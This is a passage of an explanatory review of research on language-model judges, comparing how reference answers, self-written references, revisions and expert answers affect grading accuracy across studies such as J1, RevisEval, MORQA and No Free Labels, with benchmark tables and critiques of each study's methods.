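J1 is a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. The model is given a prompt and two responses, but never a reference. It writes out its reasoning and picks a response, receiving a reward of 1 if it picks the better one and 0 otherwise. The training data comes from 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 maths problems. For maths, the worse response is one that doesn't match the known answer. For chat, a model produced the worse response by writing a distorted version of the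 prompt and answering that instead.

J1 still uses answer keys in training to determine which maths response is right. The hope is that the judge can then assess responses to new problems without one.

| Judge on JudgeBench | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 |

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 68.9. More reasoning doesn't always make a better judge. The models in the middle row learned to imitate R1's long reasoning on general problems, and they did slightly worse here than the Llama models they started from. Training J1 to reason about which response is better did improve its judging.

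However, the 8B model's stricter score rose by almost 10 points mainly because the judge changed its verdict less often when the responses swapped places. That consistency is useful, but the model's accuracy on single verdicts, averaged over the two orders, rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%. The 70B version was still wrong in about 29% of single verdicts.

During training, J1 began writing its own reference answers as part of its thinking. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made this an explicit instruction in *RM-R1*. Their judge first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, it writes its own solution and compares both responses with it. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric instead. The team trained some versions on examples of good judging from stronger models and started others from models that already reasoned at length, then used reinforcement learning on all of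 them.

Without a supplied reference, the best 32B version reached 91.8% on maths and 74.1% on code in RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors and ignore style. The previous best scores were 73% and 63%. Its accuracy on code was still about 18 points lower than on maths, a difference that an average "reasoning" score can hide.

### Revising the response into a reference

A reference that a judge writes from scratch can be correct but of little use. If someone asks for a way to cut their heating bill, a response may recommend insulation while the reference recommends a new thermostat. The reference then barely helps the judge decide whether the insulation advice is good.

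*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model correct the response under evaluation and uses the corrected version as the reference. In one example, a response converts 15°C to 77°F, and the revision changes the figure to 59°F. The judge then compares the two versions, and the difference shows the error. When there are two responses to compare, the method picks one at random to revise and uses the other as guidance.

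The team tested GPT-4 and a Llama 3.1 8B judge fine-tuned on 9,800 examples. The figures are average accuracy on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions.

| Reference in the prompt | Llama 8B judge | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama's own answer | 65.1 | not tested |
| Llama's revision | 65.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4's answer | 68.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4's revision | 70.4 | 78.1 |

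The Llama judge gained 5 or 6 points from a reference that Llama had written, and about 4 more when GPT-4 wrote the reference. By this measure, more than half of the benefit required no outside information, which supports the view that a judge can do without outside help.

It's less clear that revising beats simply answering the question. The difference for Llama is only 0.8 points, and the paper's results are inconsistent. In a separate comparison of compute use, what appears to be the same Llama revision method averages 63.6, below the 65.1 for Llama's own answer.

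Llama's own text may have helped mainly by making its verdicts more consistent. On MT-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, the judge without a reference changed its verdict in 49% of pairs when the responses swapped places. That fell to 23% with a reference and 21% with a revision. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone, since a majority vote over three reference-free verdicts lowered the Llama judge's accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

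Zhang and colleagues also compared revisions with human-written references. On translation, the open judge's Kendall correlation with human scores was 0.308 with no reference, 0.331 with a revision and 0.358 with a human reference. On story endings, the human reference lowered the correlation from 0.257 to 0.088, while a revision barely changed it, at 0.260. Human references helped more than revisions on translation, but revisions were much safer for tasks with many acceptable answers.

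### Why a self-written reference can't replace an answer key

A reference written by the judge is no better than the judge's own solution, because it lacks the outside information that a supplied reference can add.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge solves 60% of tasks. With a correct reference in the prompt its verdicts are right 95% of the time, and with a wrong reference 40% of the time. If it writes its own reference for every task, its overall accuracy is

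0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73, or 73%.

The judge would reach 95% accuracy if it were always given a correct reference, compared with 73% when it writes its own. Writing a reference first helps if the judge is right 65% of the time without one, but hurts if it is right 80% of the time, because wrong references mislead it on problems it would otherwise have judged correctly. A judge that solved 90% of tasks would reach 89.5% with its own references, so this method becomes much more attractive as models improve.

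The harmful case isn't just hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of responses to questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and compared three ways of judging them:

| Judge | No reference | Own answer as reference | Own revision as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.61 | 51.93 | 54.78 |
| GPT-4o | 69.39 | 60.32 | 70.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.62 | 55.79 | 69.21 |

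Every judge did worse when it used its own answer as the reference, and GPT-4 Turbo lost almost 13 points. This is probably partly because the team built the pairs by sampling from GPT-4o until it gave a wrong answer. The test therefore favours questions that GPT-4o gets wrong, and GPT-4o may repeat the mistake when it acts as the judge. A reference with the same error as the response is worse than none, because it seems to confirm the wrong answer.

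Revising raised accuracy on these questions by only 0.2 to 1.5 points, but it did no harm. The reviser sees both responses, one of which is correct, so it doesn't have to find the answer alone. Zhang and colleagues add that if the reviser fails to remove an error, the revision ends up about equally close to both responses and has little effect on the verdict. Revising helped far more on JudgeBench, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, although accuracy on the coding questions fell slightly.

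Writing the reference first can still help. The judge may be able to solve the problem but not do so when asked for an immediate verdict, which would explain much of what Qwen 3 gained from thinking. A confidently stated mistake in the response may also sway the judge. Solving the problem before reading the response protects against this, provided that the judge doesn't make the same mistake independently.

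The writer of the reference can also have advantages that the judge lacks. It could be a larger model, run code to check a result, or solve the problem several times and keep the most common answer. A developer who needs to grade hundreds of responses to one prompt can put much more effort into the reference than into each verdict, and can ask a person to check it. Ke and colleagues did this for their training data, correcting GPT-4's answers by hand where necessary. Those checks add outside information, so the reference's accuracy no longer depends only on what the judge can solve.

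## The case against relying on one reference answer

A reference answer can be correct and still lead a judge to the wrong verdict. When many different answers would do, a judge may mark down those that don't resemble the one in its prompt. In the *RevisEval* experiments, for example, a judge's scores agreed less with people's when it was given human-written story endings as references than when it had no reference. A judge may also penalise an answer that differs from the reference only in wording, or disregard a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training.

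### One good summary among many

Two accurate summaries of the same news article can have little in common. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests how this affects a judge. It uses FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as accurate or not. FRANK also includes a human-written reference summary of every article.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, checked 310 summaries for errors. The summaries contained 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones. Only the material shown to the model with each summary varied.

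| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Source article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really contain an error. A judge that flagged every sentence would get about 0.51, so the judge with no aid did barely better than that. (The 95% follows from the other figures in its row.)

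The reference summary alone didn't help. The judge wrongly flagged slightly more correct sentences with it than without it, although the difference could be due to chance under the team's main scoring method. Giving the judge the article alone raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference to the article then lowered precision by 0.160, erasing 82% of that gain.

Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a £4 million bridge after three years of debate. The reference summary reads, "The council has approved a £4 million bridge." The summary under review reads, "Councillors backed the bridge after three years of debate." The second summary is accurate, but the reference doesn't mention the three years of debate, so a judge that relies on the reference may mark that detail as an error.

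That explains the results with the reference alone, but a judge that also has the article could look up the three years. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two short texts instead because that takes less effort than searching a long one for the right passage. They say this is their interpretation and that they didn't measure it. If they are right, it might help to tell the judge to check claims against the article and treat the reference only as a sample of good work.

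The test is also harsh on references because the judge had to find factual errors, and a reference summary is poor evidence of what an article says. A Prometheus rubric may instead cover clarity or tone, for which a second good summary is more relevant.

The result held when the team ran the two reference conditions twice more, with balanced accuracy of 0.551 to 0.555 for the reference alone and 0.618 to 0.627 for both texts. But it comes from one judge and one dataset. The team also counted a complaint if the judge made it in any of three attempts, so more correct sentences are flagged in every condition.

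All three researchers work at the company Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, including that the reference would do worse than the article and would reduce the article's benefit. They acknowledge that outsiders can't confirm the timing, because they recorded the predictions in a private repository. They also already knew how the judge did on its own and with the article when they predicted the effect of the reference, and how it did with the reference alone when they predicted the effect of combining the two. To their credit, they report that only 32 of the 81 specific predictions they tested across the whole paper met the thresholds they had set.

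### Questions with only one right answer

Kumar and colleagues got the opposite result on questions with a single correct answer. They used 500 pairs from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and an invented one. With only the question and the answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645. It rose to 0.852 when the judge also had a passage with the relevant knowledge, and to 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead. Adding the reference answer to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Two further runs gave almost the same figures.

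The team points out that part of this gain is mechanical. A correct answer to such a question repeats the reference, so the judge only has to notice the match, and it wrongly flagged just 4.4% of correct answers. They consider it fairer to compare the share of invented answers the judge caught, which was only slightly higher with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

They conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. Translation doesn't quite fit this rule, since Zhang and colleagues found that human references improved a judge's scores for translation even though a sentence has many acceptable translations. The reason may be that good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, while good summaries can also differ in content. If so, a reference is riskier when acceptable answers differ in content than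 when they differ only in wording.

### Showing the judge several expert answers

If the problem with a reference is that it is only one good answer, an obvious remedy is to show the judge more of them. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical questions that patients had sent with photographs of skin conditions or wounds, using several answers that doctors had written to each question.

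GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored responses from three general models. Each prompt to the judge included the question, the photographs and zero to three of the doctors' answers. Two doctors for each dataset also scored the responses. They could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them. The figures are Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and the doctors' scores.

| References in the prompt | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini |
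|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.296 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.344 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.467 | 0.386 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 0.422 | 0.406 | 0.380 |

A single reference was better than none in every column, and on skin questions it more than doubled the correlation. This is good evidence against generalizing from the news experiment, since these questions are open-ended too. The most likely reason the results differ is that a doctor's answer contains information the judge lacks. A general model may be unable to identify a rash from a photograph, and the reference names it. A reference summary adds little to what the judge can get from the article itself.

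On wound questions, adding the second and third references helped GPT-4o about as much as adding the first, and helped Gemini more than the first did. On skin questions, the extra references made no consistent difference. Yim and colleagues suggest this is because the doctors' answers varied so much. A judge given three different diagnoses might accept a response that matches any of them, including the least likely. But with about 300 responses in each dataset, the small declines on skin questions could also be due to chance.

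Even with several references, the judge scored some good answers low. In another test on the wound questions, Yim and colleagues had GPT-4o score one doctor's answer against the other doctors' answers. The doctors had accepted 97.5% of one another's answers, but GPT-4o gave those answers an average of only 0.55 out of 1. It gave its own answers 0.61, although the human experts rated them lower than the doctors' answers, at 0.86. The reversal was larger in Chinese, where GPT-4o gave its own answers 0.78 and the doctors' answers 0.66, while the human expert gave GPT-4o's answers 0.66 and the doctors gave one another's 0.975.

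This looks like a judge penalising valid answers because they differ from the references, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o may favour its own writing. It also had three references when it scored its own answers and two when it scored a doctor's, so its own answers had more chances to match. And the scoring scale deducts marks for incompleteness, which would lower the scores of doctors who reply in a sentence or two.

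The study also tested Prometheus 2 7B, with the doctors' answers in its prompt. Its correlation with the doctors' overall scores was 0.14 on skin questions and 0.23 on wounds, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for GPT-4o. On skin questions it did about as well as GPT-4o at judging completeness (0.23 against 0.24) but much worse at judging factual accuracy (0.09 against 0.29). So a small evaluator can miss factual errors even when its prompt includes expert answers. However, the prompt differed somewhat from the format Prometheus was trained on, because it had several references instead of one and a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

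### Losing marks for a harmless edit

Answers that differ in content are hard to compare, so a wrong score doesn't always show a flaw in the judge. A paraphrase of the reference is a simpler test, because it deserves the same score as the reference.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its answers in specific ways, such as changing a date, adding a calculation error or ignoring a requested format. Human reviewers checked all 1,884 damaged versions.

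They also collected 516 "score-invariant" edits, which shouldn't affect the score. Some were meant to do damage, but the reviewers judged them harmless. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was told to keep every fact and detail.

In the tests with a reference, the original answer was the reference and an edited version was the response. A good judge should give full marks to the harmless edits but not to the damaged answers. The table shows how often each judge gave full marks.

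| Type of edit | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-70B | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 63% | 13% | 38% |
| Damaged long-form writing | 26% | 3% | 51% |
| Factual error | 11% | 1% | 62% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 49% | 5% | 53% |
| Reasoning error | 4% | 5% | 12% |

GPT-4-Turbo denied full marks to more than a third of the harmless edits, and Llama-3-70B denied them to 87%. Llama-3-70B caught the most errors because it gave almost nothing full marks, so counting only the errors caught makes it look like a better judge than it is.

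Prometheus 2 gave full marks to 62% of answers with a factual error but to only 38% of answers with harmless edits. Across all the damaged answers, weighted by the number of each type, it gave full marks to about 44% and marked down the other 56%. If full marks count as a verdict of "no fault", its balanced accuracy is (38% + 56%)/2 = 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The same calculation gives about 71% for GPT-4-Turbo and 55% for Llama-3-70B.

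This is surprising because the Prometheus training data included many top answers that didn't copy the reference. But GPT-4 had seen the reference when it wrote them, so they may not have taught Prometheus how much a good answer can vary.

The figures for harmless edits probably overstate the harm. Giving a paraphrase a 4 instead of a 5 counts as a complete failure here, but if the judge gives the version with an error a 2, someone who uses the scores to rank responses would still get the right order. Submitting the reference itself as the response would also help, because if Llama rarely gave full marks even to an exact copy, the problem would be general strictness rather than sensitivity to wording.

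Doddapaneni and colleagues found that judges did better with a reference than without one, but they defined a missed error differently in the two cases. When the judge had no reference, they counted an error as missed if the damaged answer scored no lower than the original. GPT-4-Turbo missed 54% of factual errors and 25% of reasoning errors this way. When the judge had a reference, they counted an error as missed only if the damaged answer got full marks, which gave the 11% and 4% in the table. A judge that became stricter when it had a reference would therefore seem to improve even if it noticed no more errors.

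Stricter scoring can't easily explain why GPT-4-Turbo improved so much with a reference. On harmless edits, it kept the same score 71% of the time without a reference and gave full marks 63% of the time with one. The reference therefore seems to have made it only slightly worse at scoring good answers. It also missed far fewer factual errors, so the reference looks worthwhile for this judge.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

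A judge that penalises every departure from the reference relies on it too much. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges rely on it too little. In *Judging Against the Reference*, they replaced correct references with false ones and checked whether the judge still graded by the reference, as instructed.

One of their examples is the statement "Iceland is made up of a series of", for which the original reference answer is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers". GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and the judge graded both sentences against both references. The judge should accept the volcanoes sentence and reject the glaciers sentence when given the original reference, and do the reverse when given the swapped one. It doesn't need general knowledge for any of these verdicts, since it only has to compare the answer with the reference.

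The questions came from four sets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science), and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). The team used about 450 questions from FreshQA and 1,000 from each of the others. They made two main kinds of swap. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers". In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same general type from another question in the same set. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell".

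For N questions with two answers each, accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with whichever reference is in the prompt:

ACC = (verdicts that follow the reference) / 2N

The accuracy gap is then

gap = ACC with original references − ACC with swapped references.

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The team tested thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. These are some of the results on SciQ, where the gaps were largest for most judges:

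| Judge | Random: original | Random: swapped | Plausible: original | Plausible: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 59.8 points with random swaps, and its accuracy of 36.2% was below the 50% expected from guessing. On PopQA its gap was 13.5 points. Many PopQA questions ask who someone is, and Lee and colleagues suggest that another person's name still makes sense as an answer.

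An accuracy near 50% could mean several things. A judge that ignored the reference and went entirely by the facts would get every verdict wrong, for an accuracy of 0%. A judge that rejected everything, or accepted everything, would get 50%. Lee and colleagues also report each kind of verdict separately, which shows what the judges did on SciQ when the reference was a random swap:

| Judge | Rejected the original answer, as it should | Accepted the swapped answer, as it should |
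|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3-30B mostly rejected both answers. They rejected the original answer because it didn't match the reference, but they usually rejected the swapped answer even though it did, so they followed neither the reference nor the facts. The thinking models made the opposite mistake and sometimes accepted both. They nearly always accepted an answer that matched the reference, but the smaller thinking model also accepted the original answer, which the reference contradicted, about three quarters of the time.

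### Evidence that the judge's own beliefs are responsible

Lee and colleagues argue that judges fail because they rely on their own knowledge over the reference. Their most direct evidence is GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases with random swaps, which it graded correctly when asked for a direct verdict but wrongly when asked to reason first. In all 50, it overrode the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the mistake and that the right answer was Shere Khan. Because the team chose cases in which reasoning had made the verdict worse, the sample doesn't show how common this is overall.

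Two further results fit this explanation. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, where a model is less likely to have a confident answer. The gap was also larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. A judge has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none that would rule out an obscure person.

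Kumar and colleagues found something similar in a judge that had no reference. On HaluEval, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when given the answer alone, but 54% when also given the question. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

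In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions that the judge had answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared. They conclude that a judge grades reliably when the reference agrees with its own answer.

But this result also counts against a simple version of their explanation. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. If disagreement were enough to make a judge fail, the judge should have done clearly worse with the original reference than with its own answer. The gap was near zero, so it did about equally well with both.

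Llama-3.3-70B gave a different answer from the original reference on 207 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. Yet in the random-swap test, it followed the original references in 97.6% of its verdicts and departed from them in only about 48. Even if all 48 were on those 207 questions, it still followed the reference in about 88% of its verdicts there. When the references were randomly swapped across the whole set, it followed them only 64.2% of the time.

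A judge therefore seems to usually accept a reference that differs from its own answer if the reference is believable. It tends to reject the reference when it is confident that the reference is wrong, or when the reference makes no sense as an answer to the question. This would explain why random swaps caused much larger drops than plausible ones, even though the team kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges judged it correct.

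### Whether a more capable judge follows the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as judges become more capable. Their results support this if capability means size. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for Qwen2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7B to 49.3 at 32B and 57.6 at 72B. For Llama 3.1, it shrank slightly, from 48.0 points at 8B to 41.1 at 70B. Larger models encode more facts, so they may be more likely to reject a false reference.

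The gap was smaller for the three reasoning judges. It was 13.8 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, compared with 49.3 for the non-thinking version, and only 2.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets, with either kind of swap, so Lee and colleagues' claim that every judge showed substantial drops is inaccurate.

Reasoning wasn't always enough. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B still had a gap of 40.0 points on SciQ, though its gap on NQ-Open was 14.6 points, compared with 23.7 for the ordinary version. Among the thinking models, the larger one was much more reliable. With only three reasoning judges, it's hard to separate the effects of size, reasoning and other training, but it seems too strong to claim that capability doesn't help.

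Asking an ordinary model to reason didn't have the same effect. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o, with these gaps on SciQ:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 |

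Reasoning narrowed the gap when the false reference was plausible but widened it when the reference was absurd, perhaps because it gave the model time to detect that the reference was wrong. The explicit instruction helped in both cases but left a large gap. The thinking models must therefore have an advantage that a request to reason doesn't provide, possibly better training in following instructions.

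How much this failure matters depends on why the reference and the judge disagree. If the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, the judge needs to follow the reference. Reassuringly, the gaps were smallest on fast-changing facts, where this is most likely. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers, and a user might prefer one that doesn't follow it. GPT-5 followed the reference almost perfectly, which earns a high score in this experiment but also means it would reproduce almost every mistake in an answer key.

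Mistakes in real answer keys probably look more like plausible swaps than random ones, so the smaller gaps that plausible swaps produced are the better guide to ordinary use. Even these were 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 19 for Qwen3-30B on SciQ. None of the thirteen judges was a trained evaluator such as Prometheus. Prometheus was trained to rely on the reference, so it might follow a wrong one more often than the general models do. But its training references were nearly always believable, so few of its training examples had a reference that looked wrong.

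## How far accuracy falls on reasoning and factual questions

People who think a judge needs a reference answer expect its accuracy to fall sharply without one on questions that have a right answer. Others think a judge can work without a reference and expect the drop to shrink as judges get better at reasoning.

The losses measured for Prometheus 2 don't show how far accuracy falls on reasoning and factual questions alone, because its benchmarks mixed maths and facts with open-ended writing. The drop looks much bigger when every question has one right answer, as Kumar and colleagues found with Gemini.

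### Ten maths problems in 2023

In a very small early test, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from two weak open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. The models answered ten maths questions from MT-Bench, the team's set of 80 two-turn chat questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 judgments for each judging prompt, and the team counted a failure whenever it called a wrong answer correct.

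GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt. It failed 6 times when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 3 times when it had a reference answer.

GPT-4 could solve some of the problems behind these failures. Zheng and colleagues give an example of an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately, but graded wrongly because the answers in the prompt misled it. They saw the same weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. This would explain why reasoning alone removed more than half of the failures, since it gave GPT-4 a chance to use an ability it already had.

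The difference between 6 failures and 3 is too small to show that a reference helps more than reasoning, especially as the 20 judgments cover only ten questions. The references may also have been faulty. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. GPT-4 might have failed less often with a verified reference.

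### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues then ran a much larger test of whether a judge can grade answers to a question that it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check.

In one of them, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under an international accounting standard. The lease costs $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 of that, so she records the remaining $4,875 as owed. A judge that treated the $3,000 payment as the year's expense would accept a response with the same error.

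Six general models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose reference answers the team had corrected, producing 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, with instructions to fail it if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of cases in which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the team used the majority verdict from five attempts. People had already marked the judges' own answers to the same questions, so the team could compare each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on the others.

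The figures below are Cohen's kappa with the human markers, for picking the correct response out of two. They come from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer as reference | Could answer: expert reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer as reference | Couldn't answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
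| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.28 on questions it couldn't answer. An expert reference raised GPT-4o and Llama to 0.80 on those questions, close to their scores on questions they could answer. The judges therefore did poorly because they lacked the answers, not because the questions were too hard to grade. A 2026 revision of the paper reports slightly different figures but the same pattern.

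A judge's own answer helped as a reference when it was right. When it was wrong, all five judges did slightly worse than with no reference, although each drop on its own could be due to chance. This is direct evidence that self-written references are limited by the judge's ability to answer the question.

More surprisingly, the judges did poorly without a reference even on questions they could answer. GPT-4o scored only 0.51 on these questions, but 0.78 when the prompt included its own correct answer. Judges that can solve a problem don't always seem to use the solution when they grade, as Zheng and colleagues had noticed with GPT-4. Part of the gain may come from more consistent verdicts, because the team counted a verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the responses changed it.

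GPT-4o did best of the six on the finance questions but answered only 68% correctly. A stronger model would have fewer questions in the right half of the table, which covers those the judge couldn't answer. On those questions, however, GPT-4o graded about as badly as Llama and Phi-4. The stronger judges differed from the weaker ones in how well they used an expert's answer. On questions they couldn't answer, GPT-4o and Llama gained more than 0.5 from it, compared with 0.36 for Qwen and 0.31 for Yi.

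### A small judge with the answer or a large one without it

Krumdick and colleagues say that a small judge with a human-written reference can do better than a large judge without one. Across all pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.56 with expert references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with none.

However, GPT-4o reached 0.64 using its own answers as references, so the larger judge did better in this comparison with references that cost almost nothing. Expert references would still be more useful on the questions GPT-4o got wrong, where it reached only 0.14 with its own answers.

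The judges also had to do more with the reference than measure how similar it was to the response. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, scored 0.26 when it compared responses with the expert answers, and the best text-embedding model scored 0.38. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are in meaning. But without a reference, Yi and Qwen both scored 0.17, lower than ROUGE with one.

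A reference answer doesn't seem to need a human author. The team gave the judges different references for the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, but this difference could be due to chance. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with expert answers edited to contain a mistake. So a developer can have a strong model draft the references and pay experts only to check them, but skipping the check could make the judge perform worse than it would with no reference.

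### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

The finance judges now look old, and a current model would answer many more of those questions correctly. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on questions that are hard for a different reason.

The questions concern perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystals instead of silicon. They ask for, for example, the median efficiency of cells with a given composition, the number of papers that meet some condition, or the change in a measure over several years. The team computed the answers to all 755 questions with database queries over 45,441 records of experimental devices. The answers are hard to check by hand because a single one may depend on hundreds of papers.

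Six systems answered every question, producing 4,530 responses. All six used the open model Qwen3-14B, but they differed in what it could look up. One answered from memory, four searched the text of papers in different ways, and one searched the text and also queried the database. Only 20.4% of the responses were correct.

Three prompted general models, Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, each judged the responses under three conditions. In the first, the judge had the computed answer and a rule for how close a response had to be, such as within 5% for a median. In the second, it had the material the system had retrieved, which meant up to eight passages and, for the database system, the queries and their results. In the third, it had only the question and the response.

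| Judge | Shown to the judge | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
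| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

With the reference, Opus made almost no mistakes. Without it, Opus's kappa fell to 0.557, still far better than chance, while kappa for the two Qwen judges fell close to zero. Balanced accuracy also fell, from about 99% to 79% for Opus and from about 87% to 57% for Qwen3-14B.

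The stronger judge lost less without the reference, but it still did worse than with it. Both Qwen judges had a higher kappa with the reference than Opus had without it, even though Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On questions like these, giving a small judge the reference helped more than replacing it with a frontier model.

The retrieved material barely helped Opus. Han and colleagues explain that eight passages can't establish a median or a trend across hundreds of papers. The two smaller judges gained more from the material, but neither reached a kappa of 0.25.

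The study has some weaknesses. Qwen3-14B wrote all the responses, so as a judge it was marking its own work, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when those answers are their own. The reference condition also supplied the marking rule, so the fall in accuracy isn't due to the missing answer alone. The rule probably matters less than the answer, since a judge can't apply a 5% margin without the median. The team also hasn't released the questions, responses or verdicts, so nobody else can check them.

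### How a wrong score can look right

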